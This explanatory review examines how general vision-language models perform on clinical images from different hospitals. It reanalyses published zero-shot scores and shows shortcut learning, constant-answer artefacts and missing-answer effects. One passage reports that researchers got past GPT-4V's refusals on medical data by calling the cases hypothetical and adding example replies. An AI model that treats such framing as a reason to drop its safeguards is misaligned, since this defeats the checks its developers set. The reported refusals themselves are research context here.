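# General Vision-Language Models on Clinical Images: What Distribution-Shift Tests Show, and the Risks for Medical Foundation Models

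## General vision-language models and the ways clinical images differ between hospitals

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text together. Some of these models score how well a caption fits a picture. Others, including current versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, answer questions about a picture in ordinary sentences. A general vision-language model is one that learned mostly from images and text on the web and was not built for medicine. It will still accept a chest X-ray, a photograph of a mole or a slide of stained tissue, and usually return an answer.

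Medical images differ between hospitals because the scanners and patients differ, and sometimes because doctors apply a diagnosis differently. Even before general vision-language models, image-reading software often lost accuracy when used outside the hospital that supplied its training data. Researchers therefore test general models on clinical images from several hospitals. The results are relevant to the debate about medical foundation models, which are large models meant to serve many clinical tasks, and about whether a general model is a sound base for one.

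### Matching captions and answering questions

OpenAI's CLIP is the standard example of a model that matches images to captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input. The two embeddings have the same length, so a program can compare them by computing the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction.

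Each training batch contains N true pairs of image and text. The program computes the cosine similarity for all N × N possible pairings in the batch, then adjusts both networks to raise the scores of the N true pairings and lower those of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the program compared each image with its own caption and 32,767 others.

The trained model can then classify images it has no specific training for, which is what "zero-shot" means. Suppose the task is to spot pneumonia. The user writes one caption per possible answer, say "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia" and "a chest X-ray of healthy lungs". The model embeds the X-ray as u and the captions as v₁ and v₂, and converts the cosines into probabilities:

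p(caption k) = exp(s · cos(u, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(u, vⱼ))

The scale s is learned during training and capped at 100. At that cap, a lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity makes one caption about 150 times as probable as the other, so a confident-looking output can rest on a slight difference in fit. The probabilities also sum to one over the captions the user supplied, so if those are only "pneumonia" and "healthy", an X-ray showing a collapsed lung will still be labelled as one or the other. Caption wording also affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, better caption templates and averaging over 80 of them raised CLIP's accuracy by almost 5 percentage points.

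Chatbots that accept images work differently. Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, describe a common design in which developers attach an image encoder to a language model that already exists. The encoder cuts the picture into patches and produces a vector for each. A connecting layer turns these vectors into image tokens, which have the same form as the vectors that stand for pieces of words in the language model. The language model takes the image tokens and the user's question as one sequence and writes its answer a token at a time:

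P(answer | image, question) = Πᵢ P(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁, image tokens, question)

This lets the model answer open questions and write reports, drawing on whatever medical knowledge the language model picked up from text. It also means the formula doesn't force the answer to depend much on the image tokens. If the question alone makes one answer likely, the model can produce that answer fluently with little use of the image.

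### What makes a foundation model medical

A medical foundation model may have the same architecture as a general model and differ only in its training data and intended use. For example, Google Research and Google DeepMind built MedGemma from Gemma 3, a general model, and the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes the steps. They first took Gemma's image encoder, a 400-million-parameter relative of CLIP called SigLIP, and trained it further on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs. They gave these pairs only 2% of the weight in the training mixture and the encoder's original web data the rest, so that the encoder would keep its ability with ordinary pictures. Next they re-adapted the language model to the altered encoder, giving medical images 10% of the weight. Finally, they trained the model on a larger model's answers to medical questions and used reinforcement learning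 (training by reward) on medical images with text.

About 32.6 million of the 33 million pairs contain small patches of tissue slides, while the largest chest X-ray source contributed some 231,000 images with reports. Many patches can come from one slide and one patient. *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (2026), TranSpread's press summary of a Chinese review of the field, makes the general point that millions of patches or video frames may represent far fewer independent patients.

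Pathology models such as UNI and Virchow2 usually turn a patch of stained tissue into an embedding and give no written answer. A laboratory then fits a small classifier to the embeddings, for instance to name the type of cancer. One expensive model can serve many such classifiers, but any flaw in its embeddings can affect all of them. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found that the embeddings also contain information about which hospital the image came from.

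### Three ways the data can change

Write x for an image and y for its label, such as a diagnosis. P(x, y) is then the probability of meeting that image together with that label. Distribution shift is any situation in which

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

so that the combinations a model meets in use differ from those in its training data. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that if nothing limits the difference, learning from the training data is arguably pointless, since performance in use could be arbitrarily bad. Any hope of predicting or repairing the damage depends on knowing which part of P(x, y) moved. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, use the standard names for the parts: covariate, prior and concept shift.

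*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images, P(x), while P(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. Castro and colleagues give the example of a model that outlines brain tumours. It was trained on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner, mostly of older patients, but the clinic that wants to use it has 1.5-tesla machines and patients with a different mix of ages. A correct method of reading scans would still be correct at the clinic, but the model learned its method from a different kind of scan, so there is no guarantee that it will work there.

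Prior shift, which medical authors more often call prevalence shift, is a change in P(y), the share of patients who have the disease. For example, patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, have regular endoscopies, and very few of the resulting images show early cancer. Developers tend to train and test on collections with a much higher proportion of cancer images, because training requires enough positive cases.

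Concept shift is a change in labelling, P(y | x), so the same image would get a different label in a different place. Two hospitals may use different grading scales, or senior radiologists may label the images at one and trainees at the other. Castro and colleagues see no clear technical fix unless someone knows how the labels changed, and re-labelling part of the data may be the only solution. A fall in measured accuracy can then reflect disagreement between two groups of doctors as much as model error.

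The three kinds of shift overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x), so if a disease becomes rarer but looks the same as before, P(x) and P(y | x) also change. Calling this prevalence shift is a claim about the cause. The cause is also hard to identify from a model's outputs. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a new scanner and a new disease rate can change the outputs in similar ways but need different remedies. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's stated probabilities to match how often it is right, can often correct for a prevalence shift, but it relies on nothing else having changed.

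### Measuring the loss

The simplest measure of the damage is the shift gap:

shift gap = accuracy at the source − accuracy at the target

The source is the setting that supplied the training data, and the target is the new setting. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review of skin imaging, reports results from an international skin-image challenge held in 2019. The best algorithm had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each diagnosis) of 82.0% on a familiar set of images and 58.8% on a set meant to reflect clinical variety. Some of this 23.2-point gap came from diagnoses absent from the training data, a problem that robustness to cameras or lighting would not have fixed.

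Radiology studies more often use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites a systematic review of 86 radiology algorithms, which found that 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC.

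A small gap does not make a model good. A model that guesses at both hospitals has a gap of zero. Nor does a gap of zero mean that a doctor can rely on the model's calls as before, and prevalence alone is enough to show why. Take a test with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of ill patients, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients:

| Share of patients who are ill | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Positive calls that are right |
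|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 3% | 27 | 97 | 22% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The positive predictive value, in the last column, falls from 79% to 22% when the share of ill patients falls from 30% to 3%, although the test would give any given patient the same result. Accuracy is 90% in every row, so the shift gap is always zero. A doctor who learned to trust the test's positive results on a hospital ward would be wrong to trust them equally in a screening clinic.

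Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, ran a competition on this problem using Barrett's images. They scored eleven teams' systems at a ratio of 100 normal images to one with early cancer. Most systems had low positive predictive values, even where the AUC was good. In the development phase, one team had a mean AUC of 0.946 in its own cross-validation (testing on held-out portions of the training data), but 0.771 on the organisers' separate development images. With the threshold set to catch 90% of cancers in those images, only 1.1% of the flagged images showed cancer, about the same as if images had been flagged at random.

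### How X-ray models learned the hospital

Before general models arrived, most medical image software performed a single task. Two studies of such software explain much of the later worry about differences between hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. They kept the Indiana images for external validation, which means testing on patients from institutions that supplied no training data.

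The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH did best on new images from those two sources combined, with an AUC of 0.931, compared with 0.815 on images from Indiana. But its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, which suggests that the higher combined score did not come from reading those hospitals' X-rays better. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so telling the hospitals apart was already a good way to guess who had pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images.

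This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being a sign of the disease. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to detect the hospital correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, another network separated ward patients from emergency patients without error, so training and using a model at one hospital does not remove the problem.

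They then tested this explanation. They drew training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and held overall pneumonia prevalence at 5% while varying how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same prevalence, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because little changed except how useful the shortcut was. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 X-rays there had a pneumonia label. Also, networks trained on images from a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as on new images from that hospital.

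The data also contained a labelling shift, because Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. The data also show how prevalence affects the share of positive calls that are correct. With thresholds set for 95% sensitivity, the NIH-trained network's positive calls were right 1.5% of the time at NIH and 40.1% at Mount Sinai, even though it ranked patients worse at Mount Sinai.

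COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Many groups trained them on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another, so every difference between the collections matched the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images from an online repository, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The detector did well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the original collections gave a similar drop, although the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region.

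DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the loss, but it persisted with simpler networks and when they counted only patients whose X-rays a radiologist had judged to show COVID-19. When they swapped the left-right markers between one infected patient's X-ray and one uninfected patient's, the detector's odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose about a million-fold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Some evidence suggested that the detectors also used the lungs themselves, but DeGrave and colleagues attributed only a minority of the performance to real signs of COVID-19.

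They also warn that external validation can miss shortcuts that work at more than one hospital. A network can recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam at a new hospital as well as at the old one. If these features correlate with the diagnosis at both hospitals, the shortcut keeps working and the shift gap stays small. Although a large gap is good evidence that something is wrong, a small one doesn't show which features the model is using.

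### Why researchers turned to general models

General models seemed to offer a way around shortcuts of this kind. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with conventional networks on seven sets of ordinary pictures that differ naturally from ImageNet, such as sketches or objects in odd positions. A conventional network made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet's own test images. Zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these sets by up to 75%. A plausible reason is that it was not trained on ImageNet, so it could not have learned that dataset's quirks. By the same reasoning, a model not trained on Mount Sinai's X-rays and labels could not have learned to associate the hospital's metal token with pneumonia.

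The analogy has limits, some of which were visible in the same work. Radford and colleagues noted that a zero-shot model can still use a misleading pattern if its web data and the test data share it. CLIP was also weak at finding tumours in images of lymph nodes, and consistent performance across hospitals doesn't help patients if that performance is poor. Adaptation also reduced CLIP's robustness advantage. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's embeddings using ImageNet's training images, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly. They tested this only on ordinary pictures. If it holds in medicine, though, adapting a general model to one hospital's images could remove the robustness that made it attractive.

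Researchers also had a practical reason to try general models on clinical images. Labelled medical images are scarce because, as Castro and colleagues note, expert annotation and confirmatory laboratory tests are expensive. The public training set that Jaspers and colleagues released for Barrett's oesophagus is, to their knowledge, the largest of its kind, and it contains 158 images of early cancer. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and a zero-shot model needs labelled medical images only for testing.

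Vision-language models reached patients and clinicians before the evidence was available. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues report that clinical applications of these models are not yet widely used in healthcare, but they count the latest chatbots among the models, and people already use those. A patient can upload a photograph of a rash, or a doctor an X-ray, without a hospital's approval.

Zech and colleagues could tell source from target because they knew which hospitals had supplied the training images. Testing these chatbots for distribution shift is harder because developers of the leading general models mostly do not disclose their training data. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023) met this problem when they tested OpenAI's GPT-4V in *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* Without a known source, researchers cannot calculate how much accuracy drops from source to target.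 They can compare a model's accuracy at two hospitals, but they often cannot tell whether its training data included images from either one.

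## The first zero-shot tests on images from several hospitals

In December 2023, Han and colleagues tested four general models without using a source domain. They showed the models images from collections that each contain several domains, and counted how often each model picked the right label with no further training and no worked examples. Those models are long out of date, but the study is still worth reading closely because later researchers reused its images and prompt, and because some of its most striking medical scores are probably misleading.

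### Four models and a multiple-choice question

The four models were CLIP, LLaVA 1.5 (an open-source chatbot with 13 billion parameters), GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that accepts images) and Google's Gemini Pro Vision. Han and colleagues ran them on 13 datasets. Seven contained images such as everyday objects, wildlife photographs and satellite pictures, four contained medical images, and two contained diagrams of molecules.

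OpenAI at first let each account send GPT-4V 100 requests a day, then raised the limit to 500 on 2 December 2023. Han and colleagues therefore started with about 180 random images per dataset and later increased this to about 1,800, drawing from every class and domain.

Each chatbot received an image, the question "What is in this image?" and a list of possible labels. It had to return one label, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and its reasoning. For tissue slides, the labels were "normal" and "tumor", and the prompt did not mention that the image showed a lymph node under a microscope.

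Of the four medical datasets, Camelyon17 is the cleanest test of a change of hospital. It contains about 450,000 small patches from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to tell whether a patch contains breast cancer that has spread. HAM10000 contains close-up photographs of skin lesions from four sources, with seven possible diagnoses. The COVID dataset contains chest X-rays from two sources, labelled as normal, ordinary pneumonia or COVID-19.

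NIH-Chest is the American X-ray collection that Zech and colleagues used, here with 15 possible answers. Han and colleagues list its two domains as hospitals, but Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, used the same dataset and labelled the two domains PA and AP, the standard abbreviations for X-rays in which the beam passes from back to front or from front to back. PA and AP images do differ, but a model's accuracy on both doesn't show how well it would work at a second hospital.

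These are the accuracies on the larger samples:

| Dataset | Possible answers | Chance | CLIP | LLaVA | GPT-4V | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 2 | 50.0% | 49.7% | 50.8% | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| HAM10000 | 7 | 14.3% | 22.6% | 16.0% | 34.1% | 33.5% |
| NIH-Chest | 15 | 6.7% | 7.6% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 11.9% |
| COVID | 3 | 33.3% | 49.0% | 42.0% | 31.3% | 51.5% |

GPT-4V did far better on everyday pictures. Office-Home contains artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs of 65 kinds of household and office object. GPT-4V named the object correctly in 88.9% of them, where guessing would give 1.5%. It averaged 77.7% across five such collections, compared with 68.9% for the best conventional method, which was trained on other domains of the same collections. But it also did poorly on satellite images, identifying the land use in only 23.8% of them from 62 options.

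Han and colleagues concluded that GPT-4V is robust to shifts among natural images but much weaker in medicine and chemistry, where it did about as well as guessing on several datasets. They called for fine-tuning on data from each specialised field. They also found that labelled examples in the prompt helped, and hoped that the work "may inspire future work towards building medical foundation models".

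The broad contrast between household objects and medical images is solid, since no sampling problem could turn 51% into 89%. Finer conclusions from the medical scores are less reliable, especially those about robustness.

### How much a score near 50% can tell

GPT-4V got 923 of 1,799 Camelyon17 patches right. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p from n images is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here gives 51.3% ± 2.3 points, or about 49% to 54%. The interval includes 50%, so the result fits a model that tosses a coin.

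Gemini classified 940 of 1,766 patches correctly, which gives a confidence interval of 50.9% to 55.6%, just above the 50% expected by chance. This is weak evidence that Gemini did better than chance, because the formula treats the patches as independent, while the sample has about 35 from each of the 50 slides. If results on patches from the same slide had a correlation of only 0.05, the interval would widen to roughly 49% to 57% and include chance.

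GPT-4V's 34.1% on HAM10000 is well above 14.3%, or one in seven, but that is the right baseline only if the seven diagnoses are equally common in the sample. About two-thirds of the images in the full collection show ordinary moles, so always answering "mole" on a sample with that mix would score about 67%, roughly double GPT-4V's result. Han and colleagues drew images from each class, which may have evened out the mix, but without the number of images per diagnosis it's hard to say how much skill 34.1% represents.

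The COVID scores raise a similar doubt. Han and colleagues describe the trends in the small and large samples as consistent, which is true for most datasets but not for COVID. Gemini fell from 64.0% on the small sample of 100 images to 51.5% on the larger one, while CLIP rose from 36.0% to 49.0%. Both changes are larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. A plausible explanation is that the two samples had different proportions of the three labels, in which case the scores depend heavily on which label each model predicts most often.

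### Unanswered questions

The number of scored answers differs between models. CLIP and LLaVA answered all 1,800 questions on NIH-Chest, and Gemini answered 1,729. GPT-4V has a score for only 535, of which it got 45 right. Han and colleagues divided by the number of answers, which gives 8.4%. If they had counted every missing answer as wrong, the score would be 2.5%. If GPT-4V had got every missing question right, it would be 72.8%. The upper figure is not believable, but the range is wide enough that the 535 answers alone leave GPT-4V's accuracy on the full set very uncertain.

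| GPT-4V on | Answers | Right | Accuracy on answers | Accuracy if missing answers count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 1,799 | 923 | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| HAM10000 | 1,606 | 548 | 34.1% | 30.4% |
| NIH-Chest | 535 | 45 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| COVID | 1,216 | 380 | 31.3% | 21.1% |

The choice also affects rankings. GPT-4V and LLaVA look about equal on NIH-Chest, at 8.4% and 8.9%, but LLaVA gave 160 correct answers and GPT-4V gave 45.

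Scoring only the questions a model answered would be harmless if the unanswered ones were a random subset. Han and colleagues suggest that answers are missing because of technical problems, such as usage limits and network faults, or because some images were so unfamiliar that the model failed to respond properly. The second cause would remove hard cases and inflate the score. GPT-4V answered all 1,800 questions about Office-Home but fewer than a third of those about NIH-Chest, a difference that network faults don't easily explain.

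Refusals are another likely cause. For *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images*, Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues (2024) used the same version of GPT-4V in November and December 2023 and found that it often declined to handle medical data. They got round this by telling it that the cases were hypothetical and by adding examples of wanted and unwanted replies to its instructions. Declining to diagnose a patient from one image may well be sensible, but studies meant to inform clinical use need to count refusals separately from right and wrong answers.

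### The images that CLIP got wrong

Han and colleagues also built a harder test by collecting up to 180 images per dataset that CLIP had misclassified and giving them to the other models. On Camelyon17, LLaVA classified 5 of 180 correctly, GPT-4V 157 of 157, and Gemini 176 of 176.

The two models that scored perfectly on supposedly difficult images scored only 51.3% and 53.2% on ordinary Camelyon17 patches. It would be odd for a model to get every hard image right and do so poorly on the rest. Han and colleagues don't discuss the perfect scores, but they cite results on images that CLIP got wrong, including medical ones, as evidence that GPT-4V is robust on challenging samples.

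There is a simple way to produce this pattern with no skill at all. Suppose a test has 900 tumour patches and 900 normal ones:

- Model A always answers "normal". It scores 50%, and its failures are exactly the 900 tumour patches.
- Model B always answers "tumour". It also scores 50% overall, but on A's failures it scores 100%.
- Model C, like A, always answers "normal". It scores 50% overall and 0% on A's failures.

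None of the three uses the picture. If CLIP behaved like A, LLaVA like C, and GPT-4V and Gemini like B, the results would almost exactly match the published ones.

The published totals allow a further check. Let w be the share of images that CLIP got wrong, f another model's accuracy on those images, and r its accuracy on the images that CLIP got right. Its overall accuracy a must then satisfy

a = w × f + (1 − w) × r

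For GPT-4V on Camelyon17 this becomes 0.513 = 0.503 × 1 + 0.497 × r, so r is about 0.02. The same sum for other cases gives:

| Model and dataset | All images | Images CLIP got wrong | Images CLIP got right (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, Office-Home | 89% | 77% | 92% |
| GPT-4V, Camelyon17 | 51% | 100% | 2% |
| Gemini, Camelyon17 | 53% | 100% | 6% |
| LLaVA, Camelyon17 | 51% | 3% | 99% |

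In the Office-Home row, GPT-4V did well on the objects that CLIP recognised and somewhat worse on those CLIP missed, which is the pattern real skill tends to produce. On Camelyon17, GPT-4V apparently failed on nearly every patch that CLIP got right. Since there are only two possible answers, it gave the opposite answer to CLIP about 99% of the time. Better reading of tissue can't explain this, because a model that read tissue better would also classify the patches that were easy for CLIP correctly.

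We can only infer from the totals that the models nearly always gave one answer, and there are other possible explanations. LLaVA uses a version of CLIP as its image encoder, so the two could share mistakes. CLIP and GPT-4V might also have responded to the same visual feature, such as the depth of the stain, and given it opposite labels, though it would be remarkable for this to happen on 99% of patches. The calculation also assumes that the 180 failures are typical of all CLIP's failures. Han and colleagues released the test cases, so anyone could settle most of this by counting labels. If nearly all of the 180 patches have the same label, the perfect scores reflect a preference for one answer.

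The two molecule datasets support the constant-answer reading. The models had to say whether a drawing showed an "active" or "inactive" molecule, and Han and colleagues concluded that CLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V had all failed at the task. Yet GPT-4V correctly classified every CLIP failure it was tested on, 179 in one dataset and 180 in the other. LLaVA got 0 of 180 and 1 of 180 right, and on the larger samples its totals differed from CLIP's by one molecule in each dataset (923 against 924, and 859 against 858). Since GPT-4V got perfect scores on a task it clearly could not do, perfect scores on tissue images are weak evidence of ability.

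Evidence from another study suggests that GPT-4V tended to answer "tumour". Ferber and colleagues gave it 60 lymph-node tiles from PatchCamelyon, a related dataset, half with tumour and half without. It identified all 30 tumour tiles but also called 80% of the normal tiles tumour, so it answered "tumour" about 54 times out of 60 and had an accuracy of 60%. On slides of bowel tissue, it gave the tumour label to every tile of lymphocytes, a kind of immune cell, and to 93% of the tiles showing debris. The sample was small and the prompt was much longer than Han and colleagues', but the lymph-node test used the same model and type of tissue as theirs.

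A program that labels every patch "tumour" has perfect sensitivity but would send every healthy patient for further tests. Separate accuracies for tumour and normal patches would reveal this problem, which overall accuracy hides.

The failure test is harder to interpret when there are more than two labels. On the HAM10000 images that CLIP misclassified, GPT-4V scored 30.8%, close to its 34.1% on the random sample, and LLaVA scored 6.7%. Han and colleagues describe GPT-4V's performance as stable, but any model whose mistakes are mostly unrelated to CLIP's will score about the same on both sets. Selecting images that CLIP misclassified also doesn't test a change of hospital, so a stable score on them is little evidence of how a model performs under distribution shift.

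GPT-4V's written explanations are no more reliable than its confidence scores. In an example from Han and colleagues, the model classified a normal chest X-ray as pneumonia with a confidence of 0.85, citing increased opacity in the lower lungs. When the prompt included two labelled X-rays, it classified the same image as normal with the same confidence and wrote that the lungs appeared clear.

### Scores for each hospital

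Pooled scores can't show whether a model does equally well in every domain. Zhou and colleagues reported Gemini's zero-shot accuracy for each domain, using 450 images per dataset and averaging over three runs. On Camelyon17, accuracy for the five hospitals was 52.0%, 51.9%, 56.4%, 54.6% and 56.7%.

Gemini's scores at the five hospitals were so close to chance that they don't show whether it could interpret the tissue images from any of them. The spread of under five points doesn't establish that Gemini is robust to a change of hospital, because a model that guessed every time would also have a small spread.

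The results also don't show that the hospitals were equally easy or hard. The fourth hospital contributed 77 images, and for a sample of that size the 95% interval around 54.6% runs from about 43% to 66%, so the test could have missed moderately large differences. With accuracies around 50%, a study would need about 390 independent images from each of two hospitals to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point gap between them.

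The gaps were wider on two other datasets. Gemini scored 62.2% on one source of COVID images and 44.2% on the other, and between 26.4% and 42.2% on the four sources of HAM10000. On NIH-Chest it scored 12.4% on PA images and 14.3% on AP images. The COVID gap is too big to be sampling noise, and distribution shift may start to affect accuracy as soon as a model has some skill. But the sources could also contain different mixes of diagnoses, and a model that gives one answer too often will score higher wherever that diagnosis is common.

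Zhou and colleagues took Gemini's near-chance scores as a sign that its training data had differed greatly from the medical images. Whether or not low scores can support that claim, they mainly mean that the test could measure little about robustness.

### Later runs on the same datasets

The closest thing to a full rerun came two years later. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, tested 15 models on 20 datasets, among them Camelyon17, HAM10000, NIH-Chest and a COVID X-ray set with four labels (healthy, bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and COVID-19). They set the results beside the best earlier scores from methods built for each dataset:

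| Dataset | Chance | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 | Claude 3 | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 50.0% | 47.2% | 48.5% | 45.2% | 94.8% |
| HAM10000 | 14.3% | 48.7% | 57.1% | 28.8% | 96.5% |
| NIH-Chest | 5.0% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 29.4% |
| COVID, four labels | 25.0% | 19.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% | 95.5% |

Scores on Camelyon17 had not improved since 2023, and the highest was 58.8%, from the open model Qwen2-VL. Scores on HAM10000 were much higher than in 2023, although different samples could account for part of the rise. Zhang and colleagues describe all the models as near-random on all the medical datasets. That is too harsh if 14.3% is the right baseline for HAM10000, but about right if the sample was mostly moles. The last column also helps distinguish weak models from flawed tests. Specialised methods exceed 94% on three of the datasets, so the labels in those datasets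 are learnable. On NIH-Chest even the best method reached only 29.4%, possibly because an X-ray can show several findings while the question allows one answer, and because software extracted the labels from written reports.

Some models again show signs of giving the same answer for every image. Intern scored exactly 50.0% on Camelyon17, which is the score a fixed answer gives on a balanced test. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the short prompt with a longer one describing normal and cancerous tissue, Intern, CogVLM and BLIP-2 all scored exactly 50.0%.

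Other entries look like scoring problems. Kosmos-2 got 18.9% on Camelyon17, far below chance, which suggests that many of its replies matched neither option and were counted as wrong. CLIP scored 0.0% on the COVID set, but it always picks one of the captions, so a mismatch in labels or procedure is a more likely cause than an inability to read X-rays. Results like these make the average over all 15 models fairly meaningless.

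Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the low scores. The longer prompts brought little consistent benefit, as Gemini gained 2.1 points on Camelyon17 but lost 16.1 on HAM10000. They then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's embeddings of labelled images. This raised accuracy on HAM10000 from 21.9% to 84.0%, so the embeddings held information that separates the diagnoses, but the zero-shot method had failed to connect that information to the diagnoses' names. This explanation is plausible for skin images, but the same procedure reached 97.0% on the COVID X-rays, where the classifier may have learned shortcuts like those that DeGrave and colleagues found.

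GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 are several generations old, so these scores don't show how well current chatbots would do. For Camelyon17, *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) reports accuracies of about 43% to 49% for a version of CLIP, depending on the method applied to its outputs, and about 61% to 69% for BiomedCLIP, a similar model trained on biomedical images and text. The study also let the models return more than one label when unsure. With one method, CLIP's answers included the right label 99.2% of the time, but only because they contained an average of 1.985 labels out of a possible two. CLIP dates from 2021, so these results are better evidence of the test's difficulty than of progress.

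*Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) gives the best hint of what newer general models can do with tissue, though it uses a different task. A model sees a reference tile and has to pick the more similar of two others. The correct tile comes from a different institution and the wrong one from the same institution as the reference, so matching by stain or scanner leads to the wrong choice. On CAMELYON16, a sister dataset of Camelyon17, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose correctly 73.0% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the best specialised pathology model. On another collection, TCGA, the best general chatbot reached only 58.9%.

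Recent figures for skin images are harder to compare. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) reports 92.6% on HAM10000 for a classifier that was trained on that dataset and also used patients' clinical information. *Skin-R1* (2025) reports 72.1% for a vision-language model adapted to dermatology, and counts HAM10000 among its familiar datasets. Neither is a zero-shot result. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 zero-shot on three other public collections. It was the best model on all three, and on one of them its top three suggestions included the right diagnosis 42.25% of the time. Unlike HAM10000, which has only seven possible answers, that test didn't provide a short list of diagnoses, so the lower figure doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 is worse than Gemini 1.5.

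It is unclear how the general models of late 2026 would score on the original four datasets. Gemini 3.1's result on matching tissue makes it likely that some would now beat 50% on Camelyon17, perhaps comfortably. The margin is hard to predict because recognising that two tiles look alike is easier than knowing which one contains cancer.

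## Whether the test images and questions were new to the model

If a new model scored 90% on Camelyon17, the score alone wouldn't show that the model works on images from an unfamiliar hospital. The Camelyon17 images have been public for years, and Han and colleagues posted their exact test cases online. A developer could have trained the model on them, knowingly or not.

Contamination means that the test images, questions or answers were in the training data. Distribution shift is a difference in kind between the test data and the training data. A chest X-ray taken this morning can't have been in last year's training data, but there may be almost no shift if the model trained on thousands of older X-rays from the same scanner.

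Zhou and colleagues define shift for general models as the difference between the pretraining data and the test data. Outsiders can't measure this difference directly while the pretraining data are secret. In *InternVL3*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) list the training data of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL as unreleased, although anyone can download Qwen2.5-VL's weights.

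### Inferring familiarity from scores

Zhou and colleagues therefore used accuracy as a proxy, comparing zero-shot scores on public datasets with random guessing. They took a small margin as a sign that the training data had represented such images poorly. The margins were small on the four medical datasets, which they then chose for their experiments on adapting models.

Han and colleagues had earlier suggested that the training data for their four models may have included PACS and VLCS, two collections of everyday pictures, because all four scored above 80% on both.

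Both inferences run into the same problem, which is that a score also depends on whether the model can do the task:

| | Model can do the task | Model cannot do the task |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on such data | High score, from skill or memory | Score near chance |
| Not trained on such data | High score, from skill that carries over | Score near chance |

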